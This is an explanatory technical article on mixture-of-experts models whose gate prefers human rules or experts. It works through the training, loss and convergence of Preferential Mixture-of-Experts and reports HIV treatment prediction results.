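# Mixture-of-experts models that prefer human expertise: routing, interpretability and predictive accuracy

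## How a mixture of experts can include human judgement

A mixture of experts is a machine-learning model made up of several predictors, called experts, and a gate, which is a function that assigns each case to an expert based on the case's features. Usually every expert is a trained model, but an expert can also be a person, such as a radiologist or a fraud analyst, or a fixed set of rules that people wrote, such as a treatment guideline. Researchers study how many cases the gate can send to the person or the rules before predictions get worse, and whether a reader can tell from the gate why a case was sent to a particular expert.

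Much of the motivation comes from medicine. In *Preferential Mixture-of-Experts*, Pradier, Zazo and colleagues (2021) point out that clinical datasets are often small and contain few examples of rare events. Some of the simple rules clinicians already use, such as not giving an excitatory drug to a patient with insomnia, have benefits that are hard to write into a training objective. They also argue that a model that agrees with such rules is easier to inspect, audit and trust, although their experiments measure predictive performance and reliance on the rules, not clinicians' trust.

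### Experts, gate and training

The idea goes back to *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991), which described a system of many separate neural networks, each of which learns to handle a subset of the training cases. The learning procedure divided the task of telling vowels apart into subtasks that very simple networks could solve. *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm* (Jordan and Jacobs, 1994) arranged the experts in a tree and treated the whole structure as a statistical model, fitted by finding the parameters that make the observed outcomes most probable.

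Take the smallest case, with one trained model f and one human rule g. The gate gives each case x a value ρ(x) between 0 and 1, and the prediction is a weighted average:

ŷ(x) = ρ(x) · g(x) + (1 − ρ(x)) · f(x)

A gate value of 0.7 gives the rule a weight of 0.7 and the model a weight of 0.3. If the rule predicts that a treatment will succeed (1) and the model predicts a 0.4 chance of success, the mixture predicts 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82. A hard gate uses only the values 0 and 1, so each prediction comes from exactly one expert.

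Training needs a measure of how bad a prediction is, usually the cross-entropy loss. For an outcome y that either happens (1) or does not (0), the loss on one case is −[y ln ŷ + (1 − y) ln(1 − ŷ)]. The forecast of 0.82 has a loss of 0.20 if the treatment succeeds and 1.71 if it fails. Confident errors have the largest losses, and predicting 1 for something that does not happen gives an infinite loss.

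Published results more often use the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positive cases that a classifier catches against the share of negative cases it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging loosens. The area equals the probability that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every predicted probability changes the cross-entropy but not the AUC.

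The gate and the experts learn together. Jordan and Jacobs trained them with expectation-maximisation, which alternates two steps. *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Chatterjee, Dey and Bose, 2026) describes these steps for a recent version. The first step calculates each expert's responsibility for each case. This is the gate's weight on the expert multiplied by the probability the expert gave to the true outcome, divided by the sum of these products over all experts. For example, if the gate gives two experts a weight of 0.5 each, and they gave the true outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their responsibilities are 0.75 and 0.25. In the second step, each expert retrains with the cases weighted by its responsibilities, and the gate's weights shift towards the responsibilities. An expert that starts out slightly better on some kind of case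 therefore trains more heavily on that kind.

A written human rule stays fixed during training, and only the gate and the model change. This lets the model specialise in cases where the rule is wrong or gives no answer. Training can produce different results from different starting points, so Pradier and colleagues advise running it several times.

Many large language models also have mixture-of-experts layers, in which a small router sends each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks. The experts in these layers are all trained sub-networks, not people or rules written by people.

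### Written rules, live people and imitations of people

Papers on these mixtures use "human expert" to mean three different things, and an accuracy figure for one does not apply to the others.

A written rule uses the same features as the model, so it has no information about the individual patient that the model lacks. Pradier and colleagues combine all the available guidelines into a single function that returns either a predicted outcome or a "not applicable" flag; when it returns the flag, the model answers alone. The advantage of a rule is that it can draw on clinical trials, long experience with cases too rare to appear in the training data, and aims such as safety and tolerability that the outcome labels may not record. It cannot account for anything outside the recorded features, and it does not reflect changes in practice until somebody rewrites it.

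A person who answers live can have information about the case that the model lacks. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that combine people and models, represents the person as a function of two inputs: the features x, some or all of which the model may share, and an input z that only the human has. z includes training and common sense, and for a doctor it might also include how the patient looked on walking in. People differ in background, experience and bias, so two of them can give different answers to the same case, and either can be wrong. The gate has to choose before the person has answered, and if it uses x alone, it can only estimate whether z tends to help in this sort of case.

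The third kind is a classifier that researchers train to imitate past human decisions. Pradier and colleagues suggest using one when there is a record of decisions but no explicit guideline. The classifier can learn habits that nobody wrote down, and it may capture some of the original z, because the recorded decisions were partly based on what doctors saw. For a new patient, however, it computes its answer from x like any other model, without any new observation by a doctor. It also reproduces whatever errors the past decisions shared. An experiment with such a classifier can show that a gate finds the regions where human habits work well. Only an experiment with people, or with their recorded answers to the same cases, can help show whether a live person would add useful information to the next case.

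### Other places where human knowledge can enter

Besides adding a separate expert, researchers have brought human knowledge into models through the choice of features, the choice of learned rules and the training signal.

Wang, Oh and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Credible Models*, let specialists mark the features they trust. When two features always move together, a linear model can split weight between them in any proportion without changing its predictions. Their method favours the trusted feature by adding a penalty of 1 for a weight of 1 on that feature, and 2 for the same weight on the untrusted one. They tested it on 143,602 hospital stays, predicting infection with the bacterium *Clostridium difficile* from 4,739 features, of which specialists had marked 264. The AUC was 0.753, against 0.760 for LASSO, a standard penalty with no such preference, and trusted features ranked far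 higher by weight. A model using only the 264 trusted features had an AUC of 0.598. When the researchers marked features at random, to mimic mistaken experts, the AUC was still 0.748.

Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, asked people to judge rules that a program had learned. From 24,508 intensive-care cases, their algorithm extracted 126 rules for predicting death in hospital, each describing a subgroup of patients. Fifteen clinicians rated each subgroup's risk relative to that of all patients, taking 41 minutes on average to complete the task. The researchers then removed or penalised the rules on which the ratings and the data disagreed most. This did not improve predictions for test patients from the same dataset. On data that the hospital database's maintainers had recoded, and on patients from later years, it improved the AUC, and performance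 levelled off at about 400 training patients, compared with about 800 for the full set of rules. Keeping only the 53 rules with the closest agreement lowered performance. The clinicians also made mistakes, underrating the danger of high blood urea and overrating that of old age by itself.

Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016), in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, trained a network to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative, using the rule that in "A but B" the sentiment of B should prevail. At each training step they shifted the network's predictions towards the rule, then trained the network to match both the shifted predictions and the true labels, giving the shifted predictions more weight over time. They reported that accuracy rose from 87.2% to 88.8%. Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*,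 repeated the experiment from 100 random starts and found that training with the rule raised accuracy by only 0.3 points on average. Applying the rule directly to the trained network's predictions raised accuracy by 1.1 points overall, and from 80.3% to 89.6% on "A but B" sentences.

The re-test gives some support for keeping a human rule as a separate component at prediction time, as a mixture does, rather than training it into a network's weights. However, it covers only one rule on one small dataset, and Krishna and colleagues also found that better word representations improved results more than the rule did. Pradier and colleagues stress that keeping the rule separate also lets the gate bypass it wherever it proves unreliable.

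### Why a preference need not cost accuracy

Wang and colleagues' penalty works because many sets of weights predict equally well, and the same is true of the gate in a mixture of experts. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients in three groups, and a written rule and a trained model can each judge any patient. In group A (50 patients), both are right 90% of the time. In group B (30 patients), the model is right 85% of the time and the rule 60%. In group C (20 patients), the model is right 70% of the time and the rule 80%. The human share is the fraction of cases that the human expert or human rule handles.

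| Patients the gate sends to the rule | Human share | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.5% |
| Group C | 20% | 86.5% |
| Groups A and C | 70% | 86.5% |
| Groups A and C, and 10 patients from B | 80% | 84% |
| All | 100% | 79% |

The best possible accuracy is 86.5%, made up of 45 correct answers in group A from either expert, 25.5 in group B from the model and 16 in group C from the rule. Because the experts tie in group A, a gate can reach that figure with any human share from 20% to 70%. These gates are equally accurate, so ordinary training may end at any of them. A designer who would like the rule used more can therefore raise the human share from 20% to 70% without losing accuracy. Past 70%, each further patient from group B sent to the rule lowers the number of correct answers by a quarter, and at 80% the mixture is already slightly worse than the model by itself. Pradier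 and colleagues search among gates whose loss stays within a set margin of an ordinary mixture's for the one that relies on the human rule most.

In practice, two experts seldom tie exactly, and they seldom need to. A success rate of 90% measured on 50 patients has a standard error of about 4 points, which is too large to distinguish a true tie from a modest difference. Whether the experts tie also depends on the loss. In group A they are equally accurate, but their cross-entropy losses differ. A model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to its predictions and is right nine times in ten has an average loss of 0.33, while a rule that assigns only probabilities of 0 or 1 has an infinite loss after a single error. A gate trained with cross-entropy therefore has to give the model some weight wherever the rule can be wrong.

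Because gate values can fall between 0 and 1, there is more than one way to measure how often the mixture uses the human expert. Pradier and colleagues report two versions of this human share, under the name coverage. The soft human share is the average gate value over all cases. The hard human share is the fraction of cases whose gate value reaches a chosen threshold. If the gate gives every patient 0.6, the soft share is 60%, while the hard share is 100% at a threshold of 0.5 and zero at 0.7. A soft share of 60% therefore does not mean that the rule decided 60% of cases. As written, both formulas also count gate values on cases where the rule returns "not applicable" and the model answers alone.

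### What makes a gate readable

A gate is interpretable if a person can see which features determine where it sends a case. Short decision trees and linear gates both qualify. A linear gate adds up one weight per feature and converts the sum into a value between 0 and 1. For example, a gate might start at −0.5, add 1.5 if the patient is over 75 and subtract 1 if a blood test is missing. An older patient with a complete record scores 1, which the standard logistic function converts to a gate value of 0.73 in favour of the rule. Without the blood test, the score is 0 and the gate value is 0.5. With hundreds of features, the list of weights becomes too long to take in, but a penalty on their size can shorten it by pushing most of them to zero. Many modern mixtures use neural networks as gates, and Chatterjee and colleagues count this among the reasons why mixtures have a reputation for being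 hard to interpret.

Reading the gate explains the routing, but the model that receives the remaining cases may still be opaque. A feature's name can also mislead readers about why it carries weight. In the intensive-care data of Gennatas and colleagues, the ratio of oxygen in a patient's blood to oxygen in the air supplied was the most important variable in both a trained model and the clinicians' ratings. The clinicians used it to judge how well the lungs worked, but in the model it served largely as a proxy for whether the patient had been intubated, which the dataset did not record. The ratio was missing for 54% of patients, most of whom were not intubated, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average value. A clinician who saw the ratio at the top of a gate's list would probably assume it reflected lung function.

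## Preferential Mixture-of-Experts: the model and its training

Pradier and colleagues' Preferential Mixture-of-Experts combines a guideline function g that people write in advance, a trained model f and a gate ρ. An ordinary mixture can have the same parts, but if f is flexible enough, ordinary training may produce a gate that never uses g. The gate then doesn't show where g would have been adequate. Preferential training therefore adds a second stage, which increases reliance on g as far as a limit on the loss allows.

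### The parts of the model

For an outcome with two possible values, g returns 1, 0 or −1, where −1 means "not applicable". A guideline function for predicting whether an HIV treatment will work might return 0 (failure) if the patient's virus has a mutation that makes it resistant to one of the drugs, 1 (success) if the patient has never missed a dose, and −1 for everyone else. Some patients meet both conditions, but g can return only one value, so its writers must decide beforehand which rule takes priority.

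The prediction is the usual weighted average, except when no rule applies:

ŷ(x) = (1 − ρ(x)) · f(x) + ρ(x) · g(x), if g(x) is 1 or 0

ŷ(x) = f(x), if g(x) = −1

Pradier and colleagues first define ρ as a hard gate. In their experiments, the model f(x) = σ(θ·x) and the gate ρ(x) = σ(w·x) are both logistic functions with weights θ and w, where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A neural network could replace either function, but a neural gate would be harder to interpret.

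### Keeping the gate's weights few

The loss includes a penalty on the size of the gate's weights, which keeps the list of them short:

L = Σ −[y ln ŷ + (1 − y) ln(1 − ŷ)] + γ‖w‖₁

The first part is the cross-entropy, summed over all training patients. The second part is an L1 penalty, equal to a constant γ times the sum of the absolute values of the gate's weights.

This kind of penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, because it adds the same amount for each unit of weight, however small the weight is. Suppose γ is 0.1. If moving the weight on age away from zero lowers the cross-entropy at a rate of 0.08 per unit, the penalty exceeds the gain and the weight stays at zero. If the rate is 0.3, the weight grows until the rate has fallen to 0.1. A penalty on squared weights adds almost nothing for very small weights, so it tends to leave many small weights and few zeros.

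Pradier and colleagues tried six values of γ from 0 to 1 and kept those that gave the best predictions on patients set aside for validation. The printed formula sums the cross-entropy instead of averaging it, so the same γ has less influence in a larger dataset.

### The two training steps

Step 1 trains an ordinary mixture by minimising L over both sets of weights. This gives the weights θ* and w* and a reference loss L*.

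Step 2 starts from those weights. It looks for the gate that minimises

−Σ ln ρ(xₙ), subject to L ≤ (1 + ε) L*

while the model's weights continue to minimise L. The number ε is the performance margin. If L* is 500 and ε is 0.1, the loss may rise to 550. Pradier and colleagues used 0.1 throughout.

The term −ln ρ is zero when the gate value is 1 and grows as the gate value falls, reaching 0.69 at 0.5, 2.30 at 0.1 and 4.61 at 0.01. Raising one patient's gate value from 0.01 to 0.02 improves the sum by as much as raising another's from 0.5 to 1, so step 2 in effect gives the most weight to patients for whom the gate relies on the rule least. Minimising the sum is the same as maximising the product of the gate values, which differs slightly from maximising the human share. For example, two patients with gate values of 0.5 each have an average of 0.5 and a sum of 1.39. With values of 0.99 and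 0.1, the average rises to 0.545 but the sum worsens to 2.31. Step 2 therefore favours the first pair, although the second has the higher soft human share.

The sum also runs over all patients, including those for whom g returns −1. The gate value does not affect these patients' predictions, so raising it has no direct penalty. But a linear gate uses one set of weights for all patients. A feature that is common among patients with no applicable rule can acquire a positive weight for that reason alone, and a clinician who reads the list could conclude that the rules work well for patients with that feature.

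### One patient in numbers

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to a patient's true outcome, and the patient's gate value is 0.95. If the rule is right, the mixture assigns the true outcome a probability of 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.99, and the loss is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. If the rule is wrong, the probability is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, and the loss is 3.22. The table gives the loss for other gate values.

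| Gate value | Loss if the rule is right | Loss if the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.92 |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 3.22 |
| 0.99 | 0.002 | 4.83 |
| 1 | 0 | infinite |

Compared with using the model alone, a gate value of 0.95 lowers the loss by 0.21 when the rule is right and raises it by 3.00 when the rule is wrong. The rule has to be right for about 14 such patients to offset one error.

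At a gate value of exactly 1, no number of correct answers can make up for an error. A hard gate that sends even one patient to the rule when the rule is wrong therefore exceeds any ceiling, so it could use the rule only for groups in which the rule made no mistakes in the training data. The preference term, as written, is also infinite whenever a hard gate sends a patient to the model, because −ln 0 is infinite, and it is the same whether the gate sends one patient or a thousand. The output of a hard gate also stays the same under most small changes to its weights, so gradient descent has no slope in the loss to follow when adjusting them.

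Pradier and colleagues trained mixtures with hard gates, and others with soft gates that they converted to hard ones after training by applying a threshold. They report results for the second kind, which they found "seems to work better in practice". They don't explain why, but a likely reason is the infinite losses that hard gates can produce. With a soft gate, an error by the rule adds a large but finite loss, so training can weigh it against the rule's correct answers. The researchers apply the threshold only when they measure accuracy, where a confident error counts the same as any other.

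The soft gate also affects what the model learns. When the rule is wrong, the loss is −ln(1 − ρ) − ln f, where f is the probability the model assigns to the true outcome. Because the gate value and f are in separate terms, a small improvement in f lowers the loss by as much as it would if the model were trained alone. When the rule is right, the same improvement has much less effect, about 25 times smaller for the patient above. Training therefore fits the model mainly to the patients for whom the rule fails.

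### The two-player game

Pradier and colleagues describe step 2 as a game between two players. The first sets the gate's weights to minimise −Σ ln ρ while keeping the loss at or below the ceiling. The second sets the model's weights to minimise the loss. A better model leaves the gate more room below the ceiling, and a different gate changes which patients the model should fit. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither player can improve by acting alone. Because the model's weights determine which gates are allowed, this is a generalised Nash equilibrium problem, which is harder to solve than a game in which each player's options are fixed.

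Suppose that all the patients in a group have the same features, and that the rule predicts success for them and is right 90% of the time. Predicting a success probability of 0.9 gives the lowest possible average loss, 0.325 per patient. The mixture can reach this prediction in many ways, such as a gate value of 0 with f = 0.9 or a gate value of 0.5 with f = 0.8, and ordinary training could stop at any of them.

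Suppose it stops at a gate value of 0.5. With ε = 0.1, the average loss may rise to 0.358, which allows a predicted probability of up to 0.959. The gate player reaches that limit by raising the gate value to 0.80. The model player then lowers f to 0.51, which brings the prediction back to 0.9. The gate player raises the gate value to 0.92, the model player lowers f to 0, and the gate player raises the gate value to 0.96. Neither player can now do better by moving alone, so this is an equilibrium.

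The gate value has almost doubled while the loss has risen by only 10%, and the mixture still predicts success for everyone in the group. However, the model's own probability of success for these patients has fallen to zero, although nine in ten of them will succeed. The model now serves only to make the mixture's prediction less certain than the rule's. A logistic model cannot go this far, because its output never reaches exactly zero and its weights must also suit other groups. But training pushes it in this direction, so a reader should not treat f as a standalone predictor. With a gate threshold of 0.97, the whole group would go to the model, which would be wrong for 90% of them. Pradier and colleagues guard against such mistakes by choosing their thresholds through cross-validation, testing them on patients left out of training.

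### The log-barrier method

The first of their two algorithms turns the game into a single minimisation over both sets of weights:

minimise −t · Σ ln ρ(xₙ) − ln((1 + ε) L* − L)

The quantity inside the second logarithm is the slack, the distance between the current loss and the ceiling. As the slack shrinks towards zero, its negative logarithm grows without limit, which keeps the loss below the ceiling during minimisation. With L* = 100 and ε = 0.1, the slack starts at 10, and one more unit of loss adds about 0.1 to the barrier term. At a slack of 0.1, the barrier term rises 100 times as steeply.

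The constant t determines how close to the loss ceiling the search ends. The search stops where the gain from more reliance balances the rise in the barrier term. If another unit of loss would reduce −Σ ln ρ by 2, the search stops 0.5 below the ceiling when t is 1, and 0.1 below it when t is 5. Pradier and colleagues set t to 5 and found that their results changed little when they varied it.

The method comes from *Interior-point methods*, a chapter of the 2004 textbook by Stephen Boyd and Lieven Vandenberghe. They prove that for convex problems (explained below), the solution for a given t is within m/t of the best value, where m is the number of constraints. With one constraint and t = 5, −Σ ln ρ would be at most 0.2 above its minimum, which is very little for a sum over thousands of patients. They recommend raising t in stages, each starting from the previous solution, because solving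 once with a fixed t works well only for small problems, good starting points and moderate accuracy. Preferential Mixture-of-Experts uses a fixed t. The bound does not apply to it because its overall problem is not convex.

The search also has to begin strictly below the ceiling. The slides *Convex Optimization*, by Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, describe a separate preliminary search for such a point. Preferential training does not need one, because step 1 ends with a slack of εL*. This works only if ε is above zero, since at ε = 0 the slack would be zero and the barrier term infinite. Pradier and colleagues warn that even from below the ceiling, too large a step can make the quantity inside the logarithm negative.

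The barrier term contains the model's weights as well as the gate's, so it rewards a lower loss even when the constraint already holds, and the model keeps improving during step 2. Merging the two objectives also changes the kind of solution the algorithm searches for. According to the paper's appendix, this is an approximate Pareto solution, where neither objective can improve unless the other gets worse, which is a different condition from a Nash equilibrium.

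### The projected gradient method

The second algorithm keeps the players separate. Each round has three parts:

1. The model's weights take a small step that lowers the loss.
2. The gate's weights take a small step that raises reliance on the rule, ignoring the ceiling. Call the result z.
3. If z breaks the ceiling, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest set of gate weights that does not.

The last part of the algorithm is the projection, which finds the allowed weights w nearest to z. It minimises ½‖w − z‖² + λL, where L is the loss. Increasing λ moves w away from z, towards weights with a lower loss. The algorithm finds the right λ by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.

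For example, suppose that the gate has one weight, w, and the loss is 100 + 10(w − 1)², with a ceiling of 110. The largest allowed weight is then 2. If the gate step proposes z = 3, bisection between 0 and 1 starts with a multiplier of 0.5 on the loss, which gives w = 1.18 and a loss of 100.3. This loss is lower than necessary, so bisection reduces the multiplier to 0.25, then 0.125, then 0.0625, where w is 1.89 and the loss is 107.9. At 0.03125, w is 2.23 and the loss is 115.1, which is too high. The correct multiplier is therefore between 0.03125 and 0.0625, and further bisection converges to 0.05, where w is 2.

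This algorithm's listing seems to contain a misprint. In the gate step, Pradier and colleagues subtract the derivative of the loss with respect to θ, but θ denotes the model's weights, so this derivative cannot be used to update w. Replacing θ with w would not fix the step, because step 2 starts at weights that already minimise the loss, and a step that only lowered the loss would leave the gate unchanged. Their text describes a gradient step on each player's own objective, which for the gate is −Σ ln ρ, and the higher human shares they report fit that reading.

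### A later method for neural networks

Koebler, Thon and Buettner (2025) adapted the approach to neural networks in *MoRE-LLM*. Their fixed expert is a set of rules that a program extracts from a trained network and GPT-4, a large language model, then edits, so the rules are not human expertise in the sense used here. They kept the constraint and the margin of 0.1, but compared the loss with that of the network alone instead of an ordinary mixture. They argue that a log barrier cannot effectively solve the problem when the gate and the model are both neural networks, but report no experiment comparing it with their replacement.

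Their replacement, dynamic barrier gradient descent, recalculates the balance between the two aims at every step. Let I be the gradient of the preference term and T the gradient of the loss, both with respect to the gate's weights. The gate moves against I + λT, with

λ = max((φ − I·T) / ‖T‖², 0)

where φ is the amount by which the loss exceeds the ceiling, capped at ‖T‖². Suppose I·T is −1, which means that more reliance on the rules would raise the loss, and ‖T‖² is 4. If the loss is 2 below the ceiling, φ is −2, the fraction is negative and λ is 0, so the gate simply moves towards more reliance. If the loss is 1 above the ceiling, λ is 0.5, and the step brings the loss down. This avoids the need to stay below the ceiling at every moment, which the log barrier requires. Koebler and colleagues also apply the preference only to cases that a rule covers, so cases without a rule do not influence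 the gate's weights.

### Whether the convergence proof holds

Pradier and colleagues offer proofs that an equilibrium exists and that the projected gradient method reaches one if its steps are small enough. The proofs rest on these assumptions:

- The sets of allowed weights are bounded, closed and convex. Without bounds, a logistic model trained on patients who all have the same outcome would increase its weights forever.
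- For every allowed setting of the model, at least one gate keeps the loss under the ceiling. This is a strong condition if the allowed set is large, because a very bad model combined with an imperfect rule may leave no such gate. The paper notes that the condition always holds if θ* and w* are the only weights allowed, and expects it to hold at each round in practice.
- The functions f and ρ are log-concave, which means that their logarithms never curve upwards. Logistic functions satisfy this.

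The paper concludes from the third assumption that each player's problem is convex. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Any local minimum of such a function is also its overall minimum, so descent cannot get stuck at a worse one. In particular, the existence proof treats the cross-entropy as convex in the gate's weights when the model is fixed.

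The paper does not test this claim numerically, but the published formula is enough to check it. As an example, we can use a patient for whom the rule is right and the model gives a probability of 0.5, with gate scores of −5, −3 and −1.

| Gate score | Gate value | Probability of the true outcome | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.503 | 0.686 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 0.524 | 0.647 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.634 | 0.455 |

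The score of −3 lies halfway between the other two, so if the loss were convex, its value there would be at most the mean of the outer values, 0.571, but it is 0.647. Because the score is a linear function of the weights, this patient's term is not convex in the weights either. The L1 penalty does not make the term convex, because the penalty is linear on either side of zero and adds no curvature there.

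The error arises because the loss contains the logarithm of a weighted sum of the model and the rule, and that sum need not be log-concave even when f and ρ each are. When the rule is right, the loss is concave in the gate's score at gate values below √f/(1 + √f), a threshold that is 0.41 for f = 0.5 and always less than one half. When the rule is wrong, the loss is convex in the gate's score.

Patients for whom the rule is wrong could in principle add enough upward curvature to make the total convex. But for a group of patients with identical features, convexity fails at low enough gate scores whenever the rule is right more often than the probability the model assigns to the rule's answer. These are the groups for which a gate starting near zero should move towards the rule.

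The set of allowed gates can also be non-convex, but the existence proof requires convexity. Suppose two patients are like the one above, and each has a feature the other lacks, so the gate can score them separately. Scores of (−5, −1) and (−1, −5) both give a total loss of 1.14, while the halfway point (−3, −3) gives 1.29. A ceiling of 1.2 therefore allows the first two gates but rules out the one halfway between them.

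The model has the same problem. The gate and the model enter the formula symmetrically when the rule is right, so with the gate value fixed at 0.5, model scores of −5, −3 and −1 produce the same three losses.

The proof of convergence has another gap. To show that the players interact weakly enough, it multiplies the gate player's objective by a constant c and makes c large, while treating the weight λ on loss as bounded. But the λ needed to hold the gate at the ceiling also grows by a factor of c, so increasing c does not seem to weaken the interaction.

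The published argument does not establish that an equilibrium exists or that the algorithm converges to one, even for the logistic functions used in the experiments, though both may still be true. Some weaker claims hold because they do not depend on convexity. For any fixed model that allows at least one gate, a best gate exists, since a continuous function on a closed and bounded set has a minimum. The log-barrier problem has a minimum for similar reasons if ε is above zero. For the log-barrier method, Pradier and colleagues claim only that gradient descent reaches a stationary point, where the slope is zero, and they describe the overall problem as non-convex.

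The loss is nearly flat when the gate score is very low. In the example, it falls by only 0.007 per unit of score at a score of −5, compared with 0.155 at −1. If the gate starts out close to zero for some group of patients, it will increase very slowly even when the rule is right about them, and step 1 may end before it has increased enough. The preference in step 2 helps because −ln ρ is steep when ρ is small.

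### What the margin guarantees

The constraint L ≤ (1 + ε)L* limits the loss on the training data. Suppose the ordinary mixture has an average loss of 0.5 per patient, which means the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigns to the true outcomes is 0.61. With ε = 0.1, the average loss can rise to 0.55 and the geometric mean can fall to 0.58.

New patients may differ from the training patients, so the constraint does not guarantee that the loss on them stays within the margin. Koebler and colleagues trained logistic and neural versions on three public datasets covering income, credit and diabetes, and the test loss stayed within the margin. The largest rise in test loss was from 0.54 to 0.59, or about 9%.

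A smaller rise in test loss can come with a larger drop in accuracy. On the credit data, the neural network alone had an accuracy of 75%. The neural mixture with GPT-4's edits had a test loss of 0.56, 4% higher than the network's, and an accuracy of 69%. Without the edits, the mixture had a higher test loss of 0.59, but its accuracy was 74%.

A hypothetical example shows how a preference can produce such a drop. In some group of patients, 65% of treatments succeed, but the rule predicts failure. An ordinary mixture predicts success with a probability of 0.65, for example by combining a gate value of 0.35 with a model that predicts certain success. If step 2 raises the gate value to 0.51, the predicted probability falls to 0.49. The average loss rises from 0.647 to 0.699, or 8%, which is within the margin. But with a cut-off of 0.5, the mixture now predicts failure for everyone in the group,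 and its accuracy falls from 65% to 35%. Lowering the cut-off to 0.45 would restore the accuracy, and the cross-validated thresholds of Pradier and colleagues may do this in practice. Their statement that the method returns to the ordinary mixture where the rules are harmful is strictly true only for a margin of zero. With a positive margin, the gate may rely on a harmful rule as long as the loss stays within the margin.

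The margin applies to the total loss, so the harm can fall on a few patients. With 1,000 patients and an average loss of 0.5, a margin of 0.1 allows 50 extra units of loss. About 20 patients could account for all 50 units if the probability the mixture assigns to each one's true outcome fell from 0.6 to 0.05.

L also includes the penalty on the gate's weights, so the cross-entropy can rise by more than the margin. If L* is 100, of which 10 is penalty, and step 2 finds a gate with a penalty of only 4, a 10% margin allows the cross-entropy to rise from 90 to 106, an increase of 18%. The constraint also covers only the soft mixture. Once a threshold has made the gate hard, a single error by the rule makes the cross-entropy infinite, so users have to check the thresholded version's performance separately.

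The reference loss from step 1 can be higher than necessary because mixtures often settle in local optima. If step 1 stops at an average loss of 0.50 when 0.40 was possible, the ceiling of 0.55 is 37.5% above what a better mixture would have achieved. Step 2 can also end with a lower loss than step 1, since the preference may push the gate out of a region where it had stalled. A preferential mixture can therefore outperform an ordinary one, but this may indicate that the ordinary mixture was badly trained.

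Pradier and colleagues say that the margin ε does not map directly to a desired level of performance. They found similar effects for margins from 0.01 to 0.2, and report that too small a margin can leave the gate unchanged from step 1. Someone who needs a particular accuracy would have to train with several margins and compare the results on patients left out of training.

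## Preferential Mixture-of-Experts tested on HIV and depression treatment

Pradier and colleagues tested their method on two sets of medical records, one from HIV patients in many countries and one from patients with depression at two academic medical centres in New England. On the HIV records, preferential training raised both the AUC and the human share compared with an ordinary mixture. On the depression records, it raised the human share but barely changed the AUC. The human expert in both studies was a written rule, and no clinician used either system.

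### Written rules and earlier mixtures for HIV

HIV drugs suppress the virus without removing it, so patients take combinations of drugs for life. The virus mutates, and some mutations make particular drugs ineffective. *Collaborative update of a rule-based expert system for HIV-1 genotypic resistance test interpretation* (Paredes, Tzou and colleagues, 2017) describes one set of written rules for judging which drugs are still likely to work. For each drug, the rules assign a penalty to each mutation and add up the penalties. A total below 10 means the virus is susceptible to the drug, and a total of 60 or more means high-level resistance. Two mutations with penalties of 15 and 30 would give 45, which counts as intermediate resistance.

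Sixteen specialists checked these rules on 160 combinations of a drug and a mutation pattern. On a five-level scale, only 3% to 6% of their individual answers, depending on the drug class, were more than one level from the panel's median. The median differed from the existing rules for 20 combinations, and the maintainers changed the rules for 18 of them.

Specialists agree less about whether a treatment will succeed. Zazzi, Kaiser and colleagues (2011), in *Prediction of response to antiretroviral therapy by human experts*, gave ten specialists the full records of 25 past cases and asked them to predict the response after eight weeks. Their accuracy averaged 64%, and they agreed only moderately with one another. A program trained on EuResist, the patient database that Pradier and colleagues later used, was right in 76% of cases, as was the best specialist. Since 15 of the 25 treatments had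 succeeded, always predicting success would have been 60% accurate. With so few cases, the gap between the program and the average specialist is about three cases.

Parbhoo, Bogojeska and colleagues (2017), in *Combining Kernel and Model Based Learning for HIV Therapy Selection*, had already built a mixture of experts with EuResist data, but both experts were trained models. One based its recommendations on patients with similar treatment histories. The other used a simplified model of the disease, with seven hidden states of health, to plan treatment over five years. The gate was a random forest of 500 decision trees.

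The researchers scored each method's recommendations for 3,000 test patients by viral load, immune-cell count and the number of resistance mutations over five years. The mixture scored 11.5, the similarity model 9.5 and the planning model 6.3. These are estimates from past records, since nobody treated patients according to the recommendations. The gate chose the planning model for about 26% of patients, mainly those who had long treatment histories and resembled few others. The gate's forest of 500 trees is too large to read, so they found this pattern by comparing the two groups of patients afterwards.

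A later version by some of the same researchers combined the two experts' models of how patients respond, instead of choosing between their recommendations. In *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models* (2018), it scored 12.5, compared with 11.5 for the earlier mixture, but this difference was smaller than the spread reported for either score.

### The HIV experiment

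EuResist holds records of more than 65,000 people who received HIV drugs between 1983 and 2018. Pradier and colleagues used data from 36,780 of them, aged 18 to 72, who had received at least three earlier treatments. Each patient was described by 384 features covering the virus's genes, clinical measurements and demographic details. The task was to predict whether a treatment would keep the virus suppressed for at least 40 days.

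They compared their two training algorithms with logistic regression, an ordinary mixture and two learning-to-defer methods, which train a model together with a gate that passes some cases to a human expert. The table gives the results, with the paper's confidence intervals in brackets.

| Method | AUC | Soft human share |
|---|---|---|
| Model only (logistic regression) | 0.64 (0.63–0.65) | 0% |
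| Learning to defer (Madras and colleagues) | 0.71 (0.68–0.72) | 54.1% |
| Learning to defer (Mozannar and Sontag) | 0.66 (0.62–0.69) | 56.8% |
| Ordinary mixture | 0.69 (0.69–0.70) | 52.9% |
| Preferential mixture, log barrier | 0.74 (0.72–0.76) | 62.1% |
| Preferential mixture, projected gradient | 0.74 (0.73–0.75) | 63.2% |

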